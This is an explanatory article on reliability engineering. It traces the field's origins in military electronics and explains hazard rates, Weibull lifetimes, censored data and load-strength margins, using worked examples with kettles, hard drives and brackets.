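# Reliability engineering: lifetime uncertainty, random failure and the limits of statistical prediction

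## What reliability engineering is and how it began

Reliability engineering is the branch of engineering that tries to make products and systems work for as long as people need them. It developed in the United States in the 1950s in response to military electronics that broke down more often than the armed services could tolerate, and engineers now apply its methods to aircraft, cars, power stations and household goods. They study how things fail, change designs and production methods to make failures rarer, and estimate how many failures to expect in use. They cannot predict when a particular unit will fail, however. An engineer may understand a type of pump thoroughly and have records of thousands of them, but still not know in which month a given pump will stop working.

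### A probability with conditions attached

Because nobody can predict exactly when an item will fail, engineers define reliability as the probability that it will perform its intended function for a stated period under stated conditions. Nearly the same wording appears in Reliabilityweb's *Introduction to Reliability Engineering*, which reproduces the first chapter of an earlier edition of Patrick O'Connor's textbook *Practical Reliability Engineering*. A reliability figure has no clear meaning until someone has specified all four parts of the definition.

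Suppose a manufacturer follows 1,000 of its electric kettles in homes with soft water, where people boil a litre four times a day. After two years, 950 of the kettles have boiled the water and switched themselves off every time. For that function, that period and those conditions, the reliability is 950/1,000, or 0.95.

The probability describes the group. Any one kettle either lasts the two years or doesn't, and 0.95 is the chance a buyer can reasonably expect beforehand, knowing only that the kettle came from this group. The chance that every kettle lasts falls as the number of kettles grows. If a landlord puts one in each of ten flats and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten last two years is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 0.60.

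A product's reliability depends on what its intended function is chosen to be. Suppose 50 of the 950 kettles have begun to leak at a seam. If the manufacturer counts a kettle as working only when it boils, switches off and does not drip, the reliability drops to 0.90, even though the kettles are the same. O'Connor gives the example of a hammer, which is for practical purposes perfectly reliable at driving tacks, has a reliability of zero at stopping a train, and falls somewhere in between at breaking rocks.

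After five years, perhaps 780 kettles are still working, which gives a reliability of 0.78. Engineers also measure the period in hours of operation, kilometres or operating cycles, whichever best measures the use that wears the item out. The household kettles each boiled 2,920 times in two years. An office kettle that boils water twenty times a day reaches that number in 146 days.

Conditions can change the reliability figure the most. If the same 1,000 kettles went to busy offices with hard water, perhaps 400 would still work after two years, a reliability of 0.40 for a product that its maker could truthfully advertise at 0.95. Engineers call the range of conditions, users and inputs for which a reliability claim holds its operating envelope. A buyer cannot use the figure to predict reliability outside that envelope.

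This definition took a while to settle. Henney, Lopatin and Zimmer (1956), in *Reliability Factors for Ground Electronic Equipment*, a handbook for the US Air Force that they called the first book on the general problem, reported that people had spent many hours looking for a wording everyone could accept. Some users wanted the average time between failures, others the number of failures per year, the hours of maintenance per hour of operation, or the percentage of missions not interrupted by equipment failure. The editors chose the "ability" of equipment to do its intended job at the intended time, and did not mention probability. They did recognize that conditions matter, and warned that a mission success rate measured by one agency might not hold for another with a different schedule of missions.

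### Failure, mode, mechanism and root cause

A failure is the event in which an item stops performing its intended function. Suppose one of the kettles doesn't switch off and keeps boiling until its owner pulls out the plug. The failure mode is the way the item failed. In this case, the switch stuck closed. A switch that sticks open is a different mode, and its effect is that the water stays cold. The failure mechanism is the physical or logical process that produced the failure. Each time the switch contacts part under load, a small electric arc melts a little of the metal, and after thousands of openings the contacts weld together. The root cause is the underlying fault that someone must correct to prevent the failure from recurring. In this kettle, the designer chose a switch rated for 10 amperes, but the heating element draws 13.

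These distinctions affect how a fault should be fixed. Fitting a new switch of the same type ends the failure but leaves the root cause in this kettle and every other of the same design. The mode is also not enough to identify the mechanism, because a broken spring can leave a switch stuck closed just as arcing can. A stronger spring does nothing about arcing. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) adds the term "failure site" for the place where the mechanism acts. To model the damage, engineers have to work out the stress at that site, which here is the surface of the contacts.

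People also have to decide what counts as a failure, and they can get it wrong. O'Connor gives the example of the Space Shuttle, whose booster rocket seals had burned on flights before the loss of Challenger without anyone classing the burning as a failure. Similarly, when a unit stops during a test because of an assembly error that everyone hopes will not happen again, the test team has to decide whether to count it, and leaving it out raises the reliability figure.

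To an inspector, quality means that an item meets its specification when it is inspected. Reliability concerns whether the item keeps working afterwards; a kettle can pass every test at the factory and fail in its second winter. Availability is the share of time in which an item is ready for use, so it depends on repair as well as on failure. In the simplest steady case it equals MTBF/(MTBF + MTTR), where MTBF is the mean time between failures and MTTR is the mean time to repair. A machine that runs for 100 hours between failures and takes one hour to repair has an availability of 100/101, or about 99 per cent. A machine that runs for 1,000 hours and takes ten hours to repair has the same availability, although it fails less often. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. A kettle that never heats can still be safe, and one that boils reliably for ten years is dangerous if its metal handle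 is electrically live.

### Tubes, radar and the first committees

Saleh and Marais (2006) argue in *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* that statistics and mass production made the discipline possible and that the vacuum tube hastened its arrival. The statistical side owes much to Walter Shewhart, who worked on production control at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. Under his method, an inspector measures small samples from the production line, plots each sample's average on a chart, and marks limits three standard deviations (a measure of spread) above and below the long-run average. The inspector looks for a cause when a point falls outside the limits and otherwise leaves the process alone. The chart keeps a factory's output steady, but it doesn't track how products perform after they leave the factory, which is when the problems of the 1940s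 began.

By the Second World War the armed services depended on radio, radar and sonar, which relied on vacuum tubes, the bulbs with a heated electrode that amplified and switched signals before the transistor. Henney and colleagues collected figures on how unreliable this equipment was. Up to 60 per cent of the airborne equipment that the services shipped to the Far East arrived damaged, and as much as half of the equipment and spares in storage became unserviceable before use. The electronic gear on bombers ran for barely 20 hours without trouble. The Navy was supplying a million replacement parts a year for 160,000 pieces of equipment, and had to keep nine tubes in the supply line for every tube in operation. The problem continued after the war, and by one report about 70 per cent of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working properly in 1949.

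Several of these numbers are upper limits, and all reached the editors second-hand. Later accounts drop some of the qualifications. The chronology in the *Reliability Engineering Handbook* omits the "up to" before 60 per cent. It also claims that 60 to 75 per cent of the radio tubes in communications equipment were failing, but gives no period more specific than the war years, so this is not a reliability figure by the definition above. The evidence still leaves little doubt that failures were common, and the equipment was growing more complex. A bomber carried about $5,000 worth of electronics before the war and as much as $750,000 worth by the mid-1950s. Robert Lusser, an engineer who had worked on tests of the German V-1 missile and later joined the US Army's Redstone Arsenal, calculated that equipment that needs all of its 100 parts, each 99 per cent reliable, works only about 37 times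 in 100.

The US government responded by forming committees. Spiegel and Bennett (1960), in *Military System Reliability*, trace them back to a joint Army-Navy committee on tube development in June 1943. In December 1950 the Defense Department formed the Ad Hoc Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment. The group's *Progress Report of Ad Hoc Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment* (1952), issued that February, recommended a permanent successor. A directive of 21 August 1952 created that successor, the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment, or AGREE. Accounts that date AGREE's founding to 1950 confuse it with the Ad Hoc Group.

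The Ad Hoc Group found that radio equipment was in trouble 14 per cent of the time, sonar 48 per cent and radar 84 per cent. It also reported that replacements of tubes outnumbered replacements of all other components by five to one. In twelve months the services had replaced about 180,000 tubes in 4,000 pieces of equipment, and about 37,000 other components in 1,850 pieces. The reported ratio seems to come from dividing the first total by the second, but the totals cover different amounts of equipment. Per piece of equipment, the services replaced about 45 tubes and 20 other components, a ratio of a little over two to one.

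Better components alone would not have solved the reliability problem, because some replaced tubes met their specification and other parts failed for several reasons. Under a 1951 Navy contract, Aeronautical Radio Inc. (ARINC) of Washington collected tubes that maintenance crews at eight military bases had removed from equipment. It sent many of them to a laboratory at Cornell University, which also examined tubes from equipment manufacturers. By August 1954 Cornell had received and tested about 100,000 tubes, and about 30 per cent had no defect by the military specification. Either crews were removing good tubes or the circuits required more of a tube than its specification did. Bell Telephone Laboratories studied 1,763 failed parts other than tubes and traced the failures in roughly equal shares to operating conditions, manufacturing defects and design deficiencies, with 15 per cent left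 unexplained.

### The AGREE report, TR-1100 and a divided discipline

Saleh and Marais treat the AGREE report of 1957 as the founding document of reliability engineering. Until then a manufacturer could prove a design with environmental tests that lasted tens of hours. AGREE wanted tests of several thousand hours, with cycles of heat, cold, vibration and switching, early enough for designers to correct the weak points before production. It also wanted suppliers to demonstrate formally, before the government accepted any equipment, that the MTBF exceeded the specified figure with a given degree of statistical confidence. The Defense Department accepted the report and reissued its section on testing as a military standard, MIL-STD-781.

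So AGREE wanted testing both to find weaknesses and to demonstrate an MTBF. Engineers looking for weaknesses hope the equipment will fail so that they can improve it, but a supplier demonstrating an MTBF hopes for no failures and needs the design to stay the same during the test. According to O'Connor, the companies that invested in AGREE testing soon reached far higher reliability than before, which he credits to the search for weaknesses. Designers working with new technology could not foresee every weakness, so they had to provoke failures and remove the causes.

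A buyer who writes a reliability figure into a contract also wants a way to judge a design before it is built. In 1956 the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), a major maker of tubes, published a method in a report called TR-1100, *Reliability Stress Analysis for Electronic Equipment*. According to Peter, Das and Pecht (2015), in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, it was the first publication of its kind. It gave mathematical models for estimating the failure rates of components, and it became the forerunner of MIL-HDBK-217, the military handbook that many later contracts required. RCA (1969) claimed that its prediction techniques had become the standard for the Defense Department and industry, and that it had been the first to apply AGREE's demonstration tests. Peter and colleagues broadly support the first claim, but the second rests only on RCA's own account.

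In the same year as TR-1100, however, Henney and colleagues wrote that giving equipment a reliability figure before a life test required far more data than existed on how components withstood practical conditions. They added that the statistical methods were available and that a start had been made.

Other engineers studied why components failed. In 1962 the IIT Research Institute and the Rome Air Development Center, the Air Force laboratory that had commissioned Henney's handbook, sponsored the first symposium on what became known as the physics of failure. Peter and colleagues, quoting William Denson, a historian of reliability prediction, describe a discipline that was by then dividing between system engineers, who specified, predicted and demonstrated reliability, and other engineers and scientists, who identified and modelled the physical causes of failure.

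The two groups would study the kettle switch differently. An engineer of the first kind collects returned switches, divides the number of failures by the hours of use, and looks for a relation between that rate and the current or temperature. This method requires many past failures and a new switch that resembles the old ones. A physicist of failure measures how much metal each arc moves and calculates how many times the contacts can open before they weld. This can work for a switch nobody has sold yet, provided that arcing destroys the switch before something else does, such as a broken spring.

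### The order of the objectives

O'Connor sided with causes, and did so in the opening pages of his textbook. In the chapter that Reliabilityweb carries he lists the objectives of reliability engineering in order of priority:

1. to prevent failures, or make them less likely or less frequent, through engineering knowledge and specialist techniques;
2. to find and correct the causes of the failures that happen anyway;
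3. to find ways of coping with failures whose causes remain;
4. to estimate the likely reliability of new designs and analyse reliability data.

He argues that working in this order is by far the most effective way to keep costs down and produce reliable products. As evidence, he cites the Japanese cars, electronics and machine tools that surprised Western competitors in the early 1980s. Their makers had relied on continuous improvement by the people doing the work, which he considers much more effective than the methods the military standards prescribed. The comparison is suggestive but rather loose, since Japanese carmakers and American defence contractors differed in many ways besides their approach to reliability.

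O'Connor saw no contradiction in ranking the estimation of reliability last, even though reliability had just been defined as a probability. In his view, the uncertainty in such estimates often runs to orders of magnitude, and engineers, unlike insurance actuaries, can change the thing they are counting. Once the kettle's designer has fitted a 13-ampere switch, the old figure of 0.95 applies to a product the factory no longer makes. In a 1985 preface, reprinted in *Practical Reliability Engineering* (O'Connor and Kleyner, 2012), he complained of the "tyranny" of a "numbers game".

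He still kept the numbers, conceding that people need values to make decisions. The current edition, by O'Connor and Kleyner (2025), has the same mixture. Its table of contents begins with what reliability engineering is, moves on to reliability mathematics, life data, simulation and prediction, and reaches design for reliability only in the eighth chapter. Students need the vocabulary first, so the chapter order may not reflect importance. However, the chapter on prediction has a section on the "fundamental limitations" of prediction directly after its introduction.

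The kettle manufacturer still has to set a warranty period, order spare switches and decide whether the new design is fit to sell, and someone will ask for a reliability figure for each decision. How wrong can the figure be before it leads to the wrong decision, and how can knowing the causes of failure help when the figure is that uncertain?

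## Lifetime as a random variable

To choose a warranty period, the kettle manufacturer needs to know how the chance of failure changes with age. The reliability at two years isn't enough, because a kettle with a fixed yearly risk and a kettle that wears out can have the same two-year figure but very different chances of failing in the fifth year. To describe this change, engineers treat the lifetime of a unit as a random variable, T, with a probability for each range of values. Each failure still has a cause, but the lifetime is treated as random because loads and strengths differ from kettle to kettle and the buyer cannot see them.

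### Survivors and the hazard rate

The reliability function R(t) is the probability that a unit is still working at age t, or R(t) = P(T > t). It starts at 1 if every unit works when new, and it never increases. For the household kettles, with t in years, R(2) = 0.95 and R(5) = 0.78.

The density of failure times, f(t) = −dR(t)/dt, is the rate at which units fail, as a fraction of the original group. The hazard rate, h(t) = f(t)/R(t), is the rate as a fraction of the units that have survived to age t. Suppose 845 of the 1,000 kettles still work after four years and 780 after five. Then 65 fail in the fifth year, so the density is about 65/1,000, or 0.065 a year, and the hazard rate is about 65/845, or 0.077 a year. A manufacturer needs the density to budget for the whole batch, while the hazard rate is more useful to someone whose kettle has already lasted four years.

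Anyone who knows the hazard rate at every age can work out R(t). Because f(t) is −R′(t), the hazard rate equals −R′(t)/R(t), which is the derivative of −ln R(t). Integrating it from 0 to t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and since R(0) = 1 and ln 1 = 0, H(t) = −ln R(t). Therefore:

R(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du

The same relation also gives the cumulative hazard from the survival probability. For the kettles, H(2) = −ln 0.95 = 0.051 and H(5) = −ln 0.78 = 0.248. The average hazard rate thus rose from about 0.026 a year over the first two years to 0.066 a year over the next three, which means the kettles wear out.

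### Items that do not age

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate has the same value λ at every age. Then H(t) = λt and R(t) = exp(−λt), which means the lifetime has an exponential distribution. Its mean is 1/λ, so under this assumption the MTBF is the inverse of the failure rate.

An item with a constant hazard rate does not age. The chance that a unit that has already reached age s will last a further time t is

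P(T > s + t | T > s) = exp(−λ(s + t))/exp(−λs) = exp(−λt)

and s has dropped out. A ten-year-old unit has the same prospects as a new one, so an owner gains nothing by replacing it before it fails. This is a reasonable description of a modem that only lightning destroys. It is a poor one of a kettle switch that loses metal at every opening.

The constant-rate assumption is popular because it reduces a lifetime to one number, and handbooks for predicting failure rates from parts lists adopted it for the same reason. It can be expensive when it is wrong. If the kettle manufacturer assumed a constant rate based on the two-year reliability of 0.95, it would expect R(5) to be 0.88. It would therefore expect about 120 claims on a five-year warranty covering 1,000 kettles, but would receive about 220.

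### The 114-year disk drive

Makers of hard disk drives often quote a figure of 1,000,000 hours, or a little over 114 years. They usually call it the mean time to failure (MTTF), because nobody repairs a failed drive, but buyers and journalists also call it the mean time between failures (MTBF). eWeek's *Hard Disk MTBF* pointed out that hard drives had existed for only about 50 years when the figure was attracting attention.

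A mean lifetime of one million hours, or about 114 years, is the reciprocal of a constant failure rate of one per million hours. At that rate, the chance that a drive running continuously fails within a year is 1 − exp(−8,760/1,000,000), or about 0.87 per cent. A company with 10,000 such drives would expect to replace about 87 of them in the first year. Even if the rate stayed constant for more than a century, few drives would fail close to the 114-year mean. Half would have failed by year 79, and exp(−1), or 37 per cent, would reach the mean.

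A manufacturer can estimate an MTTF of a million hours, more than a century, in a few weeks by testing many drives at once. Running 10,000 drives for 1,000 hours each, about six weeks, accumulates ten million drive-hours. If ten drives fail in that time, the MTTF is one million hours, but the test doesn't measure how often drives fail in their fourth year. The same calculation gives 30-year-olds an "MTBF" of 1,000 years in a country where one in a thousand of them dies each year.

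Schroeder and Gibson's *Disk failures in the real world* (2007) compared datasheet figures with replacement records for about 100,000 drives at supercomputing sites and internet companies. The datasheets gave mean times to failure of 1,000,000 to 1,500,000 hours, or annual failure rates of 0.88 to 0.58 per cent. Customers replaced about 3 per cent of drives a year on average, and 13.5 per cent in one group.

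Part of the gap arises because customers and vendors define failure differently. The customers replaced any drive that failed their tests, and one disk vendor reported finding nothing wrong with 43 per cent of the drives that customers returned. Schroeder and Gibson scaled the replacement rates down to allow for this, and most were still more than twice the datasheet rate. Testing under milder conditions than those in machine rooms may explain some of the remaining gap. So even a buyer who interprets the MTTF correctly can be wrong by a factor of two or three, and the error grows as the drives age.

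### The Weibull distribution and the bathtub curve

To let the hazard rate change with age, engineers most often use a distribution that takes its name from Waloddi Weibull, a Swedish engineer who studied fatigue in materials. It has two parameters, a shape β and a characteristic life η:

R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β) and h(t) = (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1)

The hazard rate falls with age if β is below 1 and rises if β is above 1. If β is 1, the rate is constant and the distribution is exponential. The characteristic life is the age by which 63 per cent of units have failed, whatever the value of β.

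The two kettle figures determine both parameters. H(5)/H(2) is 4.84, and under a Weibull distribution it must also equal (5/2)^β, so β is about 1.7 and η about 11.2 years. The formula then gives a reliability of about 0.44 at ten years, but this estimate deserves little trust because a curve with two parameters can always fit two data points exactly, and no kettle in the example is older than five years.

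Many products can fail in more than one way. If the causes act independently, a unit survives only if none of them occurs, so the overall R(t) is the product of the separate reliabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the hazard rates add. Adding a falling rate from manufacturing defects, a constant rate from accidents and a rising rate from wear produces the bathtub curve, which is high at first ("infant mortality"), then low and flat, then high again.

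Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, describe a lifetime model that researchers have used to simulate data storage. It adds three Weibull hazards with shapes of 0.5, 1 and 3 and characteristic lives of 22 million, 877,000 and 120,000 hours. Under this model, 100 drives running continuously would have about 3.0 failures in their first year of age, 2.1 in the second, 3.8 in the fifth and 7.9 in the eighth, if the operator replaced each failed drive with a working one of the same age. The first hazard accounts for most of the failures in the first year, and the third for most of those in the eighth. Amer and Long could not find the source of the constants in the publications people usually trace them to.

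### Units that have not failed yet

Engineers rarely observe every unit fail. Some units are still running when the study ends, and owners withdraw others before they fail. The lifetime of such a unit is right-censored, which means the engineer knows only that it exceeds the unit's age when observation stopped.

Suppose ten pumps run for up to 1,000 hours. Three fail, after 200, 500 and 800 hours, and seven are still running at the end. The average of the three failure times is 500 hours, which is far too low an estimate of the mean life, since most of the pumps have already lasted twice as long. Counting the seven survivors as failures at 1,000 hours gives 850 hours, which is still too low.

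The standard method chooses the failure rate that makes the whole record most probable. A pump that failed at age t contributes a factor of f(t), the density, to that probability, and a pump still running at age t contributes R(t). With a constant rate λ and r failures, the product is λ^r exp(−λS), where S is the total running time of all the units. This is largest when λ = r/S. Here r is 3 and S is 8,500 hours, of which 7,000 come from the pumps still running, so the estimate is 3/8,500 per hour, or an MTBF of about 2,830 hours.

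Siemroth and Park (2026), in *Are There Manufacturer Differences in Hard-Drive Reliability?*, had to deal with heavy censoring in the records of Backblaze, a cloud storage company that has published the daily status of its drives since 2013. Backblaze had withdrawn 146,943 drives, almost a third of the total, before they failed, often to make room for larger ones. Siemroth and Park left out another 21,195 drives that were already running when the records began, because their ages were unknown.

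They criticise the usual annualized failure rate, which is failures divided by drive-years, for ignoring the information in censored drives. This is a little unfair, because if the hazard rate is constant, dividing failures by total running time accounts for censoring correctly, as with the pumps. But the annualized rate does omit the drives' ages, so a manufacturer whose drives are mostly new can look better than one whose drives are mostly old. This justifies the more elaborate method.

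No formula can correct for owners withdrawing units because they are about to fail. The record misses a failure when a drive is withdrawn because it has started making errors, rather than for a reason mostly unrelated to its health, such as saving floor space. Backblaze therefore also counts a drive as failed if its staff remove it because they judge it likely to fail.

### Systems that people repair

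A kettle that is thrown away when it breaks fails only once, whereas a bus that is repaired and returned to service after each breakdown has a sequence of failures. Harold Ascher, a reliability analyst who wrote *Repairable Systems Reliability* (1984) with Harry Feingold, argued for years that engineers confused the two cases, partly because they used "failure rate" for both.

Suppose one machine runs for 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 hours between successive failures, and a second runs for 150, 80, 40, 20 and 10. Both have a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 60 hours. An engineer who puts the intervals into a distribution-fitting program gets the same Weibull curve for both, since the program ignores their order. But the first machine is improving, with four failures in its first 150 hours and one in the next 150, while the second shows the opposite pattern and needs replacing.

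Describing a repairable system therefore requires a rate of occurrence of failures, the derivative of the expected number of failures up to age t. In this example, the rate falls for the first machine and rises for the second. Ascher advised checking the sequence of intervals for a trend before fitting any distribution to them.

The two rates diverged in the disk study. In one supercomputer that Schroeder and Gibson followed for five years, the yearly replacement rate rose as the drives aged. But the times between successive replacements across the whole machine fitted a Weibull distribution with a shape of 0.71, which means a falling hazard rate. Just after a replacement, the expected wait for the next one was about four days. After ten days without a replacement, the expected remaining wait had grown to ten days. These results are consistent because the first concerns the age of the drives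 and the second concerns the time since the last replacement anywhere in the cluster. Amer and Long pointed out that the often-quoted shape of 0.7 to 0.8 does not describe drive lifetimes.

Replacing parts as they fail can also make the overall failure rate constant, even though each part wears out. Suppose a town installs 1,000 street lamps on the same day, and each lasts about two years. Hardly any fail in the first year, and many fail around the end of the second. If the town replaces each lamp when it fails, their ages gradually spread out, and after enough years the town replaces about 500 lamps every year.

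### A falling rate without improving units

The opposite illusion occurs when a group contains units of different quality. Take 500 weak units with a constant failure rate of 0.01 per hour and 500 strong ones with a constant rate of 0.001. At the start, the joint hazard rate is the simple average, 0.0055 per hour. The weak units fail faster, however, so the survivors are increasingly strong ones. At age t the weak units survive in proportion to exp(−0.01t) and the strong ones in proportion to exp(−0.001t), which gives

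h(t) = (0.01 exp(−0.01t) + 0.001 exp(−0.001t)) / (exp(−0.01t) + exp(−0.001t))

| Age in hours | Weak units left | Strong units left | Joint hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.0055 |
| 100 | 184 | 452 | 0.0036 |
| 200 | 68 | 409 | 0.0023 |
| 500 | 3 | 303 | 0.0011 |

By 200 hours the population's hazard rate has fallen by more than half, although no unit has improved. The same happens in any mixture of units with different constant hazard rates. The population's rate at each age is the average rate among the survivors. It falls at a speed equal to the variance of their rates, so it stops falling only when all the survivors have the same rate.

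The classic example is Frank Proschan's *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963), which studied the times between failures of the air-conditioning systems on a fleet of Boeing 720 jets. When he pooled the times from all the aircraft, the hazard rate fell, as if air conditioners became more reliable the longer they ran. When he looked at each aircraft separately, the times were consistent with an exponential distribution, but the mean differed between aircraft. He then proved that mixing exponential distributions with different rates always gives a decreasing hazard rate. He had at most a few dozen failures for any one aircraft, too few to rule out a modest trend, but the example still shows that a pooled hazard curve can't be assumed to describe how a typical unit ages.

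This matters when a manufacturer decides on burn-in, which means running units in the factory before selling them. In the example above, 200 hours of burn-in would more than halve the hazard rate that customers face at first, but it would destroy 432 weak units and 91 strong ones. An engineer who found out what made the weak units weak could avoid producing them and keep the strong ones. The engineer can't learn this from the falling curve, since a mixture of weak and strong units can produce exactly the same curve as units that really improve with age.

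### Do real products follow the bathtub?

Airlines used to overhaul many components at fixed ages, an expense that makes sense only if the hazard rate rises with age. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a report for the US Defense Department, Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap (1978) of United Airlines used failure records to sort aircraft components into six patterns. Only 4 per cent followed the bathtub curve. Another 2 per cent had a steady or slowly rising rate followed by a wear-out zone, and 5 per cent had a gradually rising rate with no clear wear-out age. The other 89 per cent showed no wear-out that an age limit could prevent: 7 per cent began with a low rate that climbed quickly to a constant level, 14 per cent had a constant rate throughout, and 68 per cent began with a high rate that then levelled off. Overhauling a component in this last group could do harm by returning it to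 its riskiest period.

These percentages describe one airline's components in the 1960s and 1970s, though people sometimes quote them as if they applied to all machinery. Overhauls also limited what Nowlan and Heap could see, because an airline that removes every pump at 5,000 hours has no records of pumps wearing out at 8,000. But the finding undermined the old practice, because the hazard rate should have begun to climb near the overhaul ages if the airline had set them correctly.

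Kam Wong, an engineer who studied electronic equipment, made a different criticism of the bathtub curve in *The Bathtub Does Not Hold Water Any More* (1988). He argued that the hazard rate of electronics mostly falls during their useful life, but with humps that make the curve look more like a roller coaster. He attributed each hump to a group of units with similar flaws reaching the age at which those flaws cause failure. This is the mixture effect again, except that the units deteriorate instead of having constant hazard rates.

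Schroeder and Gibson found a third shape, a curve with no flat bottom. In their five-year record, the drives in one part of the supercomputer had no replacements in the first twelve months, and those in the other part had a brief early peak that ended after a month. Replacement rates then kept rising. By the fourth and fifth years, within the drives' nominal lifetime, they were seven to ten times what the datasheets implied. Infant mortality may have been higher than the customers could see, because their logs probably left out drives that failed in factory or installation tests.

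Backblaze has much more data, and its curve of failure rate against drive age has changed shape over time. *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* compared the curves from 2013, 2021 and 2025. The annual failure rate peaked at 13.73 per cent at three years and three months in the 2013 data, 14.24 per cent at seven years and nine months in the 2021 data, and 4.25 per cent at ten years and three months in the 2025 data. In 2025, drives in their first year failed at about 1.3 per cent a year, so there was hardly any early peak.

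Backblaze concluded that drives are getting better. That is plausible, but changes in how the company buys and retires drives weaken the comparison. The early fleet included consumer drives that staff had removed from external cases, and Backblaze now retires many old drives while they still work. If it tends to retire the worse models first, the ten-year-old drives in the 2025 data come disproportionately from better models, which partly explains the low peak.

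Amer and Long's preprint is the most thorough attempt to separate these effects. They analysed 504,624 Backblaze drives of 99 models, with 31,881 failures between April 2013 and June 2026. The fitted hazard rate for the whole fleet follows a bathtub curve, falling in early life and rising at older ages, but the ready-made bathtub curve from the simulation studies predicted 2.4 times as many failures as occurred. Knowing which drive models were in the fleet helped much more than choosing carefully between distributions. Including the differences between drive models improved the forecasts, on a standard score, about 4.3 times as much as replacing one Weibull curve with two. The hazard rate also changes with age differently from model to model, so the fleet's curve may not describe any individual drive.

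Doyle (2026), in *Q2 2026 Drive Stats*, reported 1,498 failures among 354,415 Backblaze drives from April to June, an annualized rate of 1.73 per cent, compared with the 1.36 per cent Backblaze had reported for the whole of 2025. One Seagate model with an average age of almost ten years failed at 2.46 per cent a year, while another that was a year old failed at 3.3 per cent.

Age explains little of the latest rise. The rate for the previous quarter was 1.24 per cent, on 1,030 failures, according to the figures by model in *HDDは「古いほど壊れる」とも限らない？*, an article in the Japanese trade publication ITmedia. Three models account for more than half of the 468 additional failures. One of them went from 39 failures to 111, although its drives, almost nine years old on average, were only three months older. That jump is far too large to be chance, and no smooth curve of hazard against age would produce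 it. Something else changed, perhaps the workload, the conditions in the data centre or the way staff decide that a drive has failed.

Forecasts that ignore jumps of this kind look more certain than they are. When Amer and Long assumed that each model's failure rate did not shift from year to year, the ranges meant to contain 95 per cent of annual failure counts contained only 44 per cent. Allowing for good and bad years raised this to 92 per cent. An operator who stocks spares for an average year will therefore run out much more often than the fixed-rate forecast predicts, even if the average is right.

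The choice of curve matters more to an archive that plans to keep the same drives for fifteen years than to a company ordering next year's spares. Amer and Long found that models with similar three-year forecasts could differ by up to 18 percentage points in the share of drives predicted to survive fifteen years. Only 2 per cent of the recorded running time came from drives older than eight years, so the data provide little basis for choosing between the models.

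## Why failure times vary: load, strength and damage

A hazard curve describes how many units fail at each age, but it doesn't explain why one kettle lasts two years and another from the same carton lasts ten. A laboratory could usually find out why the switch in one kettle welded shut after 6,000 openings and the switch in another after 15,000. The first switch may have a thinner layer of silver on its contacts, or its owner may have a damp kitchen and use the kettle more often. Engineers treat such lifetimes as random because hardly anyone records these differences in materials, manufacture, use and environment.

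In *Hardware Reliability*, Dasgupta and Hu give the usual definition of reliability as a probability, but add that it "is not a matter of chance" because engineers have to build it into a product. The two statements are compatible because the probability reflects how much the units and their uses differ, which engineers can change.

### Variation and ignorance

An engineer may be unable to predict a lifetime because units and loads differ (aleatory uncertainty), because the engineer doesn't know enough about those differences (epistemic uncertainty), or for both reasons. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that more data reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

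Suppose a factory makes brackets that hold a toolbox to the side of a lorry. The force that breaks a bracket averages 500 newtons, with a standard deviation of 40. An engineer who breaks 20 brackets to estimate the average will typically be wrong by about 9 newtons (40/√20), and one who breaks 2,000 will typically be wrong by less than 1. But the strength of the next bracket will still typically differ from the average by about 40 newtons, because testing more brackets doesn't reduce the variation between them.

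Li and colleagues treat variation as a property of the structure, but Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. Their definition fits factory practice better. If the factory buys an X-ray machine that reveals cavities in each bracket, inspectors can explain some of the variation that they couldn't before. However, Li and colleagues are right about a bracket picked at random from the pile, which is how most buyers pick.

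### When the load exceeds the strength

In the simplest model of failure, an item fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. Suppose the force on the bracket in an emergency stop averages 350 newtons, with a standard deviation of 30 newtons because drivers, roads and toolboxes differ. The average bracket can withstand 150 newtons more than the average jolt, but a hard jolt may still break a weak bracket.

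Let S be the strength, L the load and M = S − L the margin, so that the bracket breaks if M is below zero. The mean of M is the difference of the two means, μS − μL. If strength and load are independent, their variances add, even though the loads are subtracted from the strengths, because variation in either one spreads the margin out. The standard deviation of M is therefore √(σS² + σL²). If S and L are normally distributed, M is too, and the probability of failure is

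P(M < 0) = Φ(−β), where β = (μS − μL)/√(σS² + σL²)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the mean plus z standard deviations. For the bracket, β is 150/√(40² + 30²) = 150/50 = 3, and Φ(−3) is 0.00135, so new brackets would fail in about one of every 740 emergency stops.

Designers often describe a margin by the safety factor, the average strength divided by the average load. Here it is 500/350, or 1.43. If a less careful supplier delivers brackets with the same average strength but a standard deviation of 60, the safety factor is still 1.43, but β falls to 150/67.1, or 2.24. The probability of failure rises to about 0.0127, more than nine times its previous value.

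Because of this sensitivity, an imprecise estimate of the spread in strength leaves the failure probability very uncertain. If an engineer breaks 20 brackets and measures a standard deviation in strength of 40, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true value runs from about 30 to 58. Even if everything else is known exactly, the failure probability could then be anything from 0.0002 to 0.011. Breaking 500 brackets would narrow the range to between about 0.0009 and 0.0020.

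Li and colleagues work through a similar case, with a mean resistance of 50, a mean load of 20, and standard deviations of 10 and 4 respectively. The formula gives a failure probability of 0.00267. When they vary each mean by 10 per cent either way and the standard deviations by one unit, the failure probability ranges from about 0.00005 to 0.028. They consider this range too wide to be useful, and recommend finding out which parameters affect the result most before collecting more data.

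### Weak parts that a small sample misses

Brackets of average strength contribute almost nothing to the failure probability. The most likely failure is that of a bracket with a strength of about 404 newtons under a jolt of about the same size. Only about one bracket in 120 is that weak, so a sample of 50 has roughly a two-in-three chance of containing none. The engineer must then rely on the shape of the normal curve in a range where the sample has no brackets.

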